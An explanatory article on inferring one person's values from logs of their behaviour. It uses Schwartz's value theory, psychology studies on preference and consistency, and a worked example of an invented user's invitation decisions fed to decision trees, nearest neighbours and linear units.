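# Learning one person's values from records of their behaviour

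## The task, its terms and a small example

Value inference means trying to work out what a person cares about from what they do. A computer program receives a behavioural record, which is a log of one person's actions and any information it holds about their circumstances and options. The program uses the record to produce a description of what matters to that person. The description must be good enough to guide advice or action in situations the record does not contain.

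Records of behaviour come in many forms. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 79 chat histories that 18 people had exported from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used observations of 12 people's computer use, covering at least four days each. *LogToPersona* (2026) describes a system that needs only one day of phone logs, though it infers routines and demographic traits rather than values. Commercial products collect similar material while people use them. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein) reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that the coding assistant Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK) describes personal agents that read email and shop for their owners. An agent that answers invitations for someone needs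 some idea of which ones that person would want to accept.

One reason to infer people's values from their behaviour instead of asking about them is that people answer such questions badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that users often struggle to articulate their needs and motives even when asked, and writing a full account of oneself for a machine is also laborious. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) add in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that questionnaires tend to draw incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. In the study by Koo and colleagues, participants who read profiles computed from their own chats recognised patterns that they had sensed but never put into words. This is weak evidence, since a plausible description is easy to agree with. But before they saw any output, the participants had also written down how they thought their values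 differed from one relationship to another, and those notes agreed with the system's inferences more often than chance would explain.

Researchers still usually check inferred values by asking people directly. The standard tool is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in which people rate how similar described persons are to themselves. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a version with 57 descriptions, each rated from 1 to 6. It averages the ratings for each of 19 values, then adjusts for the respondent's overall average. This produces a value profile, which is a list of values with a number for how much each matters to one person. Because of the adjustment, each number is relative to the person's other ratings, so someone who rates everything highly and someone who rates everything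 low can have the same profile. Most accuracy figures in this field compare inferred values with questionnaire results, which is somewhat awkward given the criticisms of questionnaires.

The other reason for studying one person's record is that averages over many people misdescribe individuals. In an example from Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the average yields a direct model, which suits the 40% poorly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found people asking for behaviour that a model should avoid by default but allow on request, and its analysis suggests that comparisons between pairs of answers lose these conditions.

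*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) roughly measures how much knowing the individual improves predictions. It uses answers from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire given to people in more than 70 countries, and tests how well some of each person's answers can be predicted from the rest. On the coarser version of the task, guessing the majority answer was right 65% of the time. A small language model, trained on other respondents and then given 200 of the person's own answers, reached 75%. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, did no better than the majority guess with the same 200 answers. The person's own answers therefore improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, but a model had to be trained to use them. Survey answers are also cleaner than the data in a log of behaviour.

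### Dana's log

Dana is an invented user whose assistant has a record of eight evening invitations. For each invitation, the record includes the hours of work Dana had due the next day and how close she is to the person inviting her, on a scale from 1 (barely an acquaintance) to 5 (family or a best friend).

| Dana's answer | Invitations (hours of work, closeness) |
|---|---|
| Accepted | (0,2), (0,5), (1,4), (2,5) |
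| Declined | (1,1), (3,2), (3,4), (4,3) |
| Not yet answered | (3,5) |

Dana's ninth invitation comes from her sister, on a night when Dana has three hours of work due. She has previously accepted an invitation from someone equally close when she had two hours of work due, and declined one from someone one step less close when she had three. The assistant has to predict whether she will accept this time. To be of much use beyond invitations, it also has to infer why.

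To predict her answer, one can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to put new cases into categories. The two numbers are the features, the measured properties the program uses to tell cases apart. "Accepted" and "declined" are the labels, and the eight answered invitations are the training data, the examples the program learns from. A program could score perfectly on those eight by memorising them, so researchers keep some cases out of training and check the program's predictions against them afterwards. This is called a held-out test. With Dana, one could train the program on the seven invitations other than (3,4) and see whether it predicts that she declined that one.

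A good score on such a test shows that the program predicts actions, but not that it has learned anybody's values. In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly 99% of the time. A system that correctly infers the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in its model of the plan would make it less accurate than the first system.

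A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a given situation. On the night of (3,4), for example, Dana preferred working to going out. A value is a lasting aim or standard that guides a person's choices across many situations, such as being there for her family or doing her job well. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates both from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. Dana may have stayed in that night because she wrongly believed the deadline was firm.

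Some methods try to learn a reward function instead of a value profile. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is by the person's own standards, and it can cover cases that a list of 19 values leaves vague. The planner is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. If Dana always overestimates how long her work will take, she will decline more invitations than her reward function warrants. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed actions to the reward function that would explain them, which requires assuming something about the planner.

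Three more terms concern what surrounds the inference:

- A prior is how probable the system takes each hypothesis about the user to be before it sees the user's record. Dana's assistant might start out thinking it likely that people put a sister ahead of an evening's work.
- A boundary condition is a fact or rule fixed from outside the record that narrows which values the system may infer or how it may act on them. "Never decline a relative without checking first" would be one.
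- Identifiability is the question whether enough data of a given kind would single out one answer. If Dana answered ten thousand invitations, each described by the same two numbers, would only one account of her values be left standing?

### From a record to weights on values

Liscio and colleagues divide the work into steps. Value identification settles which values are relevant to a context. Value-system estimation then works out how one person ranks or weighs them. Aggregation combines many people's rankings into one for a society, so a system that serves a single user doesn't need this step. The order matters because a value missing from the list can't receive weight. If the list for Dana's evenings contains only "work" and "closeness", an assistant cannot learn that she declines because she likes being alone. A list that suits one context also may not suit another. Liscio and colleagues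 give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order in a pandemic.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this pipeline into mathematics. They take the list of values as given. Their method then learns what each value means in the domain, in the form of a function that scores every option by how far it promotes that value, and lastly it learns the weights that one person places on those scores. Their running example is a driver with two routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. Scores are costs, so they are negative, and higher is better:

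| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

This driver cares twice as much about efficiency but still takes the less efficient route, because the fuel saved outweighs the small loss of time. An observer who inferred the driver's priorities from the choice of route alone would get them backwards.

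To learn the driver's values, the system has to work back from choices to weights. Suppose it sees only that the driver took the motorway. The motorway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so the choice makes sense whenever 0.3 times the weight on efficiency is less than 0.8 times the weight on sustainability. That rules out any driver who weights efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability, and leaves everyone else, including drivers who care nothing for efficiency. Further choices, between routes with other trade-offs, are needed to narrow the range. The weights also depend on the units. If time is measured in minutes instead of hours, the "twice" becomes a different number, even though the driver has not changed.

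Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone in the domain shares roughly the same understanding of each value, that the scores combine by weighted addition, and that people choose rationally by their own weights. The last assumption amounts to treating each person as an error-free planner.

### A short history

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended the algorithms for machines that learn a skill from an expert and for scientists who want to discover the goals of natural systems. They assumed optimal behaviour, and two of their three algorithms required the complete policy, meaning the agent's choice in every possible situation. The third needed only a finite set of observed sequences. *Inferring Human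 Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) argued that human values are too complex to write down by hand and proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour, with a prior that favours simple hypotheses. By 2018 the field had grown large enough for *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) to treat it as both a problem and a family of methods. Much of the later work on language models used averages over all users or the values of groups. Critics objected that sorting people by demographic category invites stereotyping, and Jiang and colleagues proposed starting from the individual. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also do this, by conditioning a model's advice on one person's profile.

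### The argument behind the task

Anyone who expects to learn Dana's values from her log relies on an argument of roughly this form:

P1. The person has values that hold fairly steady across situations and over time.

P2. Those values make a difference to what the person does.

P3. The record contains the person's actions, together with the options and circumstances in which the person acted.

P4. A system can work out values from actions so described.

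Therefore a system can learn the person's values from the record.

These premises matter when the assistant applies what it has learned from Dana's responses to invitations to another kind of decision, such as whether to take a job offer. Predicting whether she will accept an invitation doesn't require all of them. A classifier could correctly predict her response to her sister's invitation even if Dana had only habits and no values.

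Schwartz's theory supports P1 because it defines values as goals that apply across situations, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh build directly on that theory. The chat study raises some doubt about P1. Using only inferred value profiles, a classifier could match a held-out conversation to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing, so people express different values to different people. This is compatible with P1 if each relationship merely brings out some of a stable set of values. But a log drawn from only one part of Dana's life may then give a lopsided profile.

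P2 can hold for a value that has never affected a person's actions, as long as it would do so in some situation. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He would act differently if a scorpion turned up, but someone reading his log would find no sign of this value. He thinks a system can often fill such gaps by inferring one value from another. For example, anyone who cares about their health will presumably object to scorpions.

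P3 is the premise that ordinary logs most clearly fail to meet. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes that the walker knew the opening hours, it will infer a liking for walks and miss the wish for a drink. They also describe similar errors when the system assumes people had options they did not have, or when the log covers only part of a long-term plan. A web history, for example, may contain months of course notes but no trace of the exam. Dana's small log has the same problem, because it does not record whether she was ill on the night of (3,4) or whether she could have moved the work to the weekend.

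Even if all that were repaired, P4 could still be false, because a full description of the options and circumstances leaves out what the person believed and wanted. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Telling which is true takes prior information, such as knowing that Ben hates anchovies. Liscio and colleagues doubt P4 more generally. Because people's values are often implicit even to themselves, they expect computation on behavioural data alone to give poor estimates. They want the system to also collect the reasons people give for their choices and prompt them to reflect. On that view, Dana's assistant should at some point ask her why she stayed in.

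## What counts as a value, and how far values show in actions

If the assistant asks Dana why she stayed in on the night of (3,4), she might answer that she felt like an early night, that she never goes out on Tuesdays, that she thought the deadline was firm, that her colleagues expect everyone to finish on time, or that she cares about doing her job well. Only the last is a value. The others are a want, a habit, a belief and a social norm, and any of them could have led to the same entry in her log.

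A want is a pull towards something a person feels at a particular moment. A habit is an action that familiar surroundings trigger after enough repetition, with little thought about the result. A social norm is a rule that people follow at least partly because others expect it. A rough way to tell a value from these is to ask what would change the action. Dana's belief about the deadline stops mattering once somebody corrects it, a habit tends to lapse when the surroundings change, and a norm has much less influence when nobody will find out. A value should outlast all of these changes, though the person may then act on it differently.

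A smoker who wants to stop may still buy a packet every day, and a system that had only her purchases would rank cigarettes above her health. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) discusses a similar case, an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. Philosophers call the second desire higher-order because it is about another desire. The smoker's craving is a want, while her health is plausibly a value. Her purchases are good evidence of the craving but poor evidence of how much she values her health, since a smoker who cared nothing for her health would buy the same packet.

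Someone who scrolls through social media until 2 a.m. is harder to classify. She may want to see the next post, believe each time that she will stop in five minutes, or pick up the phone in bed out of habit. Habits can persist even when the reward has gone. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinemagoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. If the scroller starts charging her phone in the kitchen and goes to sleep at eleven without missing it, the scrolling was mostly habit. If she gets up to fetch the phone, she wanted something from it, which might even serve a value, such as keeping up with news from a country where her family lives.

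The last case is a man who buys his aunt a birthday gift out of duty. The gift may reflect a value, because some people sincerely care about meeting their obligations to their family, whether or not anyone is watching. But it may also come from fear of a scolding, and it would be a mistake to infer from it that he enjoys shopping or is fond of her.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

A revealed preference is the ranking that an observer reads off someone's choices. A stated preference is the ranking that the person reports. An endorsed preference is one that the person would stand by after thinking it over with accurate information. In the three cases they might look like this:

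| Person | Revealed | Stated | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Smoking over going without | Stopping | Stopping |
| Scroller | The feed over sleep | Sleep, if anyone asks | Sleep on most nights |
| Giver | Buying the gift over not buying it | Delight in giving it | Staying in touch with his aunt, perhaps without gifts |

Revealed preferences leave out the reasons for a choice and any struggle behind it. Sotala describes a test in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that pointing at one tray means getting the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so receive two. Read literally, their choices reveal a preference for fewer treats.

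Stated preferences leave out whatever people don't know, or would rather not admit, about themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, survey what 22 AI safety researchers and related writers had proposed about human values by early 2019. They report an experiment in which people explained why they had preferred certain faces that they had not in fact chosen. They also cover the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that most of the values people declare are rationalisations for seeking status. His claim seems too strong as a general rule, but it is a reason not to accept the giver's professed delight as the real reason for his purchase.

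Endorsed preferences come closest to what most people mean by values, but nobody can observe them directly. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, cited in the survey, they are what a person would want with more knowledge, more time to think and better self-control. What the person would want may depend on how they reflect. Sotala points out that working through one moral dilemma can weaken the intuitions a person decides against, so the order in which they take up several dilemmas could change their eventual views. Stuart Armstrong's example in the survey is a person who does not want to live past a hundred but will, every year, want to live one more year, so whether they endorse reaching 101 depends on when they are asked.

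Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger also summarise, divide preferences differently, into liking, wanting and approving. All eight combinations of the three occur. Someone scrolling a feed at 2 a.m. may want it without liking or approving of it, while a man buying a gift may approve of the purchase without wanting or liking it. They propose facial expressions, body language or questionnaires as evidence of liking, revealed preferences as evidence of wanting, and stated preferences as evidence of approval. The gift is a counterexample to using revealed preferences as evidence of wanting, since the man makes the purchase without wanting it in the ordinary sense.

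A behavioural record mostly contains revealed preferences, with some stated ones in the messages. Endorsed preferences show less clearly. A smoker may search for nicotine patches, and someone who scrolls late at night may install an app that locks her phone at midnight. Installing the app is arguably stronger evidence of what she endorses than a hundred late nights of scrolling, because she is choosing to restrict her own later choices.

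### Schwartz's circle of values

The list of values that researchers in this field use most is Schwartz's. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, belongs to a tradition that treats values as the criteria by which people judge actions, other people and events. His theory has ten of them:

| Value | What the person aims for |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
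| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

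The order matters because the values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one slice, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so a single action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement and power lie across from benevolence and universalism. Dana's ninth invitation is a clear example of this conflict, because an evening with her sister serves benevolence but somewhat hinders achievement. According to the theory, people who give high priority to one of two opposing values tend to give lower priority to the other, though they need not dislike it.

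Researchers test the circle with multidimensional scaling. They ask many people to rate the values, then place the values on a plane so that those whose ratings rise and fall together lie close to each other. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues, 2012) applied this technique to ratings from 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The refined theory has 19 values because it splits some of the original ten, dividing universalism into concern for equality, care for nature and tolerance, and adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. The smoker's health falls under personal security. The data supported treating the 19 as distinct and largely matched the predicted order around the circle.

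In the 57-item questionnaire, each of the 19 values has three descriptions. Suppose Dana rates the three about caring for people close to her 6, 5 and 6, and the three about achievement 5, 5 and 4. Her averages are 5.7 and 4.7. If her average over all 57 ratings is 4.2, subtracting it, which statisticians call centring, gives adjusted scores of 1.5 and 0.5. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a shorter related questionnaire, the Human Values Scale, which yields ten scores. Its answers run from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all", so a low raw number means a strong value. Anyone who trains a model on both questionnaires has to reverse the answers to one of them.

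Centring also creates some of the opposition between values, because the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so if one goes up, at least one other must go down. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), therefore specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. Borg and Bardi use a model called unfolding to test whether values form a circle. It places people and values in the same space, with each person nearest to the values they rate highest. The test is fair because the model does not assume a circle.

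*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on data from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies come in a similar order. A program that returned the average profile, using no information about Dana, might therefore match her questionnaire fairly well. A program would have to be more accurate than the average profile to show that it had learned something from her log.

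### Values as traces of past reward

Schwartz's theory describes which values people have. Sotala asks what a value is, and starts from the standard answer in economics and decision theory, a utility function. This function assigns numbers to outcomes, much as a reward function does. Economists can build one from observed choices alone, without knowing the reasons for them.

Sotala thinks this also makes it a bad definition of value. It has trouble with internal conflict, as in the addict's case, and with values that change. It ignores experience, although wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain and an intervention can suppress one without the other. It also gives no guidance in new circumstances. Sotala's example is American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress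 made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Landowners lost little that they cared about. Working that out requires knowing why people valued control of their land, and a ranking of outcomes leaves those reasons out.

Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards. In this theory, the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from that point on, so a situation can have high value without being rewarding in itself. An agent learns faster if it groups together situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that human concepts partly serve this purpose, and defines values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and which the person has come to value for their own sake. The brain may store the value, at least in part, as the good or bad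 feeling that the concept carries. If Dana's evenings with relatives have mostly gone well, she comes to associate "family" with a good feeling, which may last even through a year of dull dinners. Something she values only as a means would lose its appeal once it stopped leading to rewards.

Some of the evidence for this theory is suggestive. DeepMind's Atari-playing program learned to represent game states of similar value close together, even when they looked different. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but when their bodies lack salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. So the brain apparently recalculates such feelings to suit the circumstances, as the theory requires. But Sotala concedes that the framework isn't specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people such as the smoker act against their higher-order desires.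 Sotala also calls the decision to give liking more weight than wanting a preliminary conjecture.

If Sotala is right, a log leaves out the most important information. Dana's record shows that she accepted four invitations, but not whether she enjoyed any of those evenings.

### Things in the mind or descriptions of behaviour

Turchin and Denkenberger call theories like Sotala's internalist, because they hold that values exist in the brain whether or not anyone tries to learn them. Behaviourist theories hold that values exist only in behaviour, such as choices or expressions of approval. Turchin argues that values are useful descriptions and that no separate object in the mind corresponds to them. One observer may count a mountain with several summits as one mountain and another as three, and neither is wrong. Similarly, he thinks one can describe a person's motives with values, drives, social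 roles or competing sub-personalities. A person's thoughts, declarations, emotions and actions may each suggest different values, and no hidden fact settles which are real. Actions can also hide motives completely. Someone who badly wants cake but is equally determined to diet may do nothing, and so show neither motive.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, takes the opposite view. In a 2018 essay that Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length, Kosoy says value is a natural concept that any good theory of intelligent agents will need, since an intelligent agent is one that pursues its goals effectively. Aliens with values are easy to imagine, so the concept is not a quirk of human psychology. It can also be useful without being perfectly sharp. The sun's centre of mass is slightly vague, because it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can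 still work with it. Kosoy adds that someone who denied that values exist at all would have no reason to do anything.

Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), also answers the objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions. People often change what they do when they learn that they have been behaving irrationally. Kosoy takes this to suggest that the irrationality comes from limited time, limited information or random noise rather than from their preferences. The scroller fits this account if she sets an alarm after noticing how late it gets. The smoker fits it less well, since she has known about the harm for years. Kosoy also suspects that much of the research on irrationality would fail to replicate.

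Kosoy's argument depends on agents forming a natural category. *Agency is not a natural kind* disputes this, arguing that people have constructed many different ways of seeing things as agents. In the discussion of that essay, one participant replies that evolution and reinforcement learning still make agency a rather natural concept.

Turchin's mountain example shows less than it seems to. People who disagree about the number of summits can still agree about the height of the ground at every point, and a map that puts a valley where there is a ridge is wrong. Likewise, descriptions of Dana's values could use different terms but would still have to agree on what she would do in new circumstances. Turchin's claim that values predict behaviour badly matters more for an assistant. If it is true, then P2, the premise that values make a difference to what people do, is doubtful even if values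 are real.

### A man slumped in an alley

One of Turchin's main pieces of evidence is an experiment reported in Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). Forty seminary students filled in questionnaires about their religious outlook. At a later session, each had to walk to another building to give a short talk, either about careers for seminary students or about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger. The experimenter told some that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they were expected now, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

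Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. The rate was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those who were late. Judging from these percentages, the unhurried group had only about eight students and the late group about ten, so the exact rates are uncertain. The measures of religious outlook did not predict who would help. Of those about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Greenwald (1975) reanalysed the data and argued that they supported an effect of the parable, contrary to the original conclusion.

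The students' values may still have affected whether they helped. The experiment did not measure how much each student valued helping people, and seminary students may not vary much in that respect. The late students also had a considerate reason to hurry, because the experimenter was relying on them. Batson, Cochran and colleagues (1978) tested this explanation in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* by telling some students that their participation was vital to the research and others that it was not. Hurry reduced helping mainly among those who thought the researcher needed them. On this reading, the students were torn between helping the researcher and helping the person they passed, and an observer who recorded only that they walked past would have mistaken their conscientiousness for indifference.

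Turchin also cites the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards became abusive. This support is weaker since *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) showed from archival material that the experimenters had coached the guards.

### Single acts and long averages

Broader evidence comes from research on personality traits. It bears on values only indirectly, because traits describe how a person tends to behave, while values concern what the person thinks important. Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in Deceit*, gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. The average correlation between two honesty tests was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies of many traits and found that correlations between trait measures and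 behaviour seldom rose much above 0.3. Turchin treats 0.3 as roughly the limit of prediction.

Funder and Ozer (1983), in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation*, converted the results of famous experiments on the power of situations to correlations, so that they could be compared with the 0.3 typical of traits. The effect of hurry on the seminary students came to about 0.39. Situations therefore predicted behaviour somewhat better than traits usually do, but both left most of its variation unexplained.

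The limit also applies to single acts, and an assistant can use many. Suppose a value accounts for 9% of the variation in single acts, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, and that the other 91% comes from circumstances that vary independently from one act to the next. In an average over *k* acts, the contribution of the value stays the same, while the variation due to circumstances shrinks to 0.91/*k*. The correlation between the value and the average is then the square root of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91/*k*):

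| Acts in the average | Correlation with the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 8 (the length of Dana's log) | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

By the same reasoning, if single honesty tests correlate at 0.23, the average of nine should correlate at about 0.73 with the average of nine others. Epstein (1979), in *The Stability of Behavior*, found this pattern in records that people kept daily. Two single days usually resembled each other only weakly, but averages over many days were highly stable.

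These figures are optimistic for most logs, because circumstances often repeat. If all eight of Dana's invitations arrived in the same busy month at work, averaging them would not remove the effect of that month. Mischel and Peake (1982) made a related objection in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency*. They observed 63 college students on 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as arriving at lectures on time and keeping tidy notes, and averaged repeated observations of each kind. Students were fairly consistent within one kind of behaviour, with an average correlation of about 0.65 over time. The average correlation between different kinds was only about 0.13.

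This is a problem for P1, the claim that values hold steady across situations. A thousand observations of Dana's punctuality would reveal a lot about how punctual she is but very little about her notes. Yet by the same arithmetic, an average over 19 kinds of behaviour that correlate at 0.13 would correlate at about 0.74 with an average over 19 other kinds. So the evidence is compatible with a broad disposition that weakly influences each kind of act. To find it, a system needs a varied record more than a long one, and eight evening invitations offer very little variety.

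In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) tested how strongly values themselves relate to behaviour. They listed everyday actions that express each of the ten values and compared people's value ratings with how often they performed those actions. In one study people reported their own behaviour, and in others a partner or peer reported it. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The self-reports probably exaggerate the links, since someone who sees herself as adventurous may both rate stimulation highly and remember her adventures. The partners' and peers' reports are a partial check on this.

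Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain much of why some values are more closely tied to behaviour than others. Most people help a friend who asks, whether from benevolence or because refusing would be rude, so helping does little to show how much someone cares. Few people feel pressure to go paragliding, so that choice better reflects a person's values. P2 therefore holds up better for some values than for others, and it is weaker for the two in Dana's log, benevolence and achievement. Driving three hours on a weeknight to help her sister move a sofa would be better evidence of how much she values her family than going to her sister's birthday dinner, which most people would feel obliged to attend.

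## Decision trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks applied to a user's log

Dana's assistant could use a decision tree, nearest neighbours or a neural network, all standard classifiers, to predict whether she will accept her sister's invitation on the night when she has three hours of work due. Each can fit her eight earlier answers without a mistake, but their predictions for this invitation differ.

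### A decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether Dana has at most two hours of work due. To choose the first test, the program tries every cut-off on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, the probability that two records drawn at random from a group have different labels, if the first is put back before the second draw. If a share *p* of the answers in a group are acceptances, the impurity is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)². Dana's log has four acceptances and four refusals, so its impurity before any split is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible with two labels.

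Splitting at two hours of work puts three invitations on one side, all of which she declined, so that group has an impurity of 0. The other side has four acceptances and one refusal, which gives 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2. No other test does as well:

| Test | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|
| No work due | 0.33 |
| At most 1 hour | 0.38 |
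| At most 2 hours | 0.20 |
| At most 3 hours | 0.43 |
| Closeness at least 2 | 0.43 |
| Closeness at least 3 | 0.47 |
| Closeness at least 4 | 0.38 |
| Closeness 5 | 0.33 |

The program then repeats the search inside the group that is still mixed. The only invitation Dana refused in that group is (1,1), from somebody she barely knows, and the test "closeness at least 2" separates it from the four she accepted. The finished tree predicts that Dana accepts if she has at most two hours of work due and the closeness is at least 2. It fits all eight records and predicts that she will decline her sister's invitation, because she has three hours of work due and the tree predicts a refusal above two hours at any closeness.

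However, the tree does badly on a held-out test. If the program trains on the seven invitations other than (3,4), the best first split is "closeness at least 4", with an impurity of 0.21, against 0.23 for the work condition, "at most two hours". Closeness, rather than work, now appears to be Dana's priority. The new tree predicts that she accepts every invitation from someone with a closeness of 4 or 5, and accepts others only when she has no work due. It wrongly predicts that she accepted (3,4), and it reverses the earlier prediction about her sister's invitation, which it predicts she will accept.

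Trees are generally unstable in this way, and the usual remedy is a random forest. It averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random sample of the records drawn with replacement and usually limited to a random selection of features at every split. A random sample of eight records from Dana's log would leave out (3,4) about a third of the time, so a forest would contain some trees that put work first and some that put closeness first. It would give a probability that she accepts, which represents the uncertainty better than a flat "decline".

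### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the log instead of building a rule from it in advance. For each new case, it finds the most similar past case and predicts the same answer. The simplest measure of similarity is the straight-line distance between the two cases, plotted on a graph with work on one axis and closeness on the other.

The sister's invitation is at (3,5). Dana accepted (2,5), which differs by one hour, and declined (3,4), which differs by one step of closeness. These two are equally near, so the method gives no answer. Programmers often break ties by consulting more neighbours, but that fails here. The next two, (1,4) and (4,3), are also equally far away, and Dana accepted one and declined the other. The same is true of the two after that.

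Changing the distance measure does break the tie. If a step of closeness counts double, (3,4) is two units away, so (2,5) is the nearest case and the prediction is "accept". If an hour of work counts double, (3,4) is the nearest and the prediction is "decline". The programmer may make this choice without noticing, for example by recording work in half-hours instead of hours, which doubles every difference in work and makes the prediction "decline". A common precaution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result. In Dana's log both features happen to have the same standard deviation, about 1.4, so the tie remains.

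Equal spread doesn't mean that the two features matter equally to Dana. Her values determine whether this night is more like one with the same amount of work or one with an equally close friend, and those values are what the assistant was supposed to learn.

### From one linear unit to a neural network

A neural network is made of units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and pass on a number. The smallest possible network has a single unit. For Dana, one such unit might subtract the hours of work from the closeness and predict "accept" if the result is at least 1.5. Another might subtract one and a half times the work and accept at 0.75 or more. The scores are as follows:

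| Invitation | Dana's answer | Closeness − work | Closeness − 1.5 × work |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | Accepted | 2 | 2 |
| (0,5) | Accepted | 5 | 5 |
| (1,4) | Accepted | 3 | 2.5 |
| (2,5) | Accepted | 3 | 2 |
| (1,1) | Declined | 0 | −0.5 |
| (3,2) | Declined | −1 | −2.5 |
| (3,4) | Declined | 1 | −0.5 |
| (4,3) | Declined | −1 | −3 |
| (3,5) | Not yet answered | 2 | 0.5 |

Both rules get all eight answers right. The equal-weight rule accepts the sister's invitation, because its score of 2 is above the cut-off of 1.5. The rule that counts work one and a half times declines it, because its score of 0.5 is below the cut-off of 0.75. The answer also depends on the cut-off. With the same extra weight on work, a cut-off of 0.25 would also fit all eight records, and the rule would then accept the invitation.

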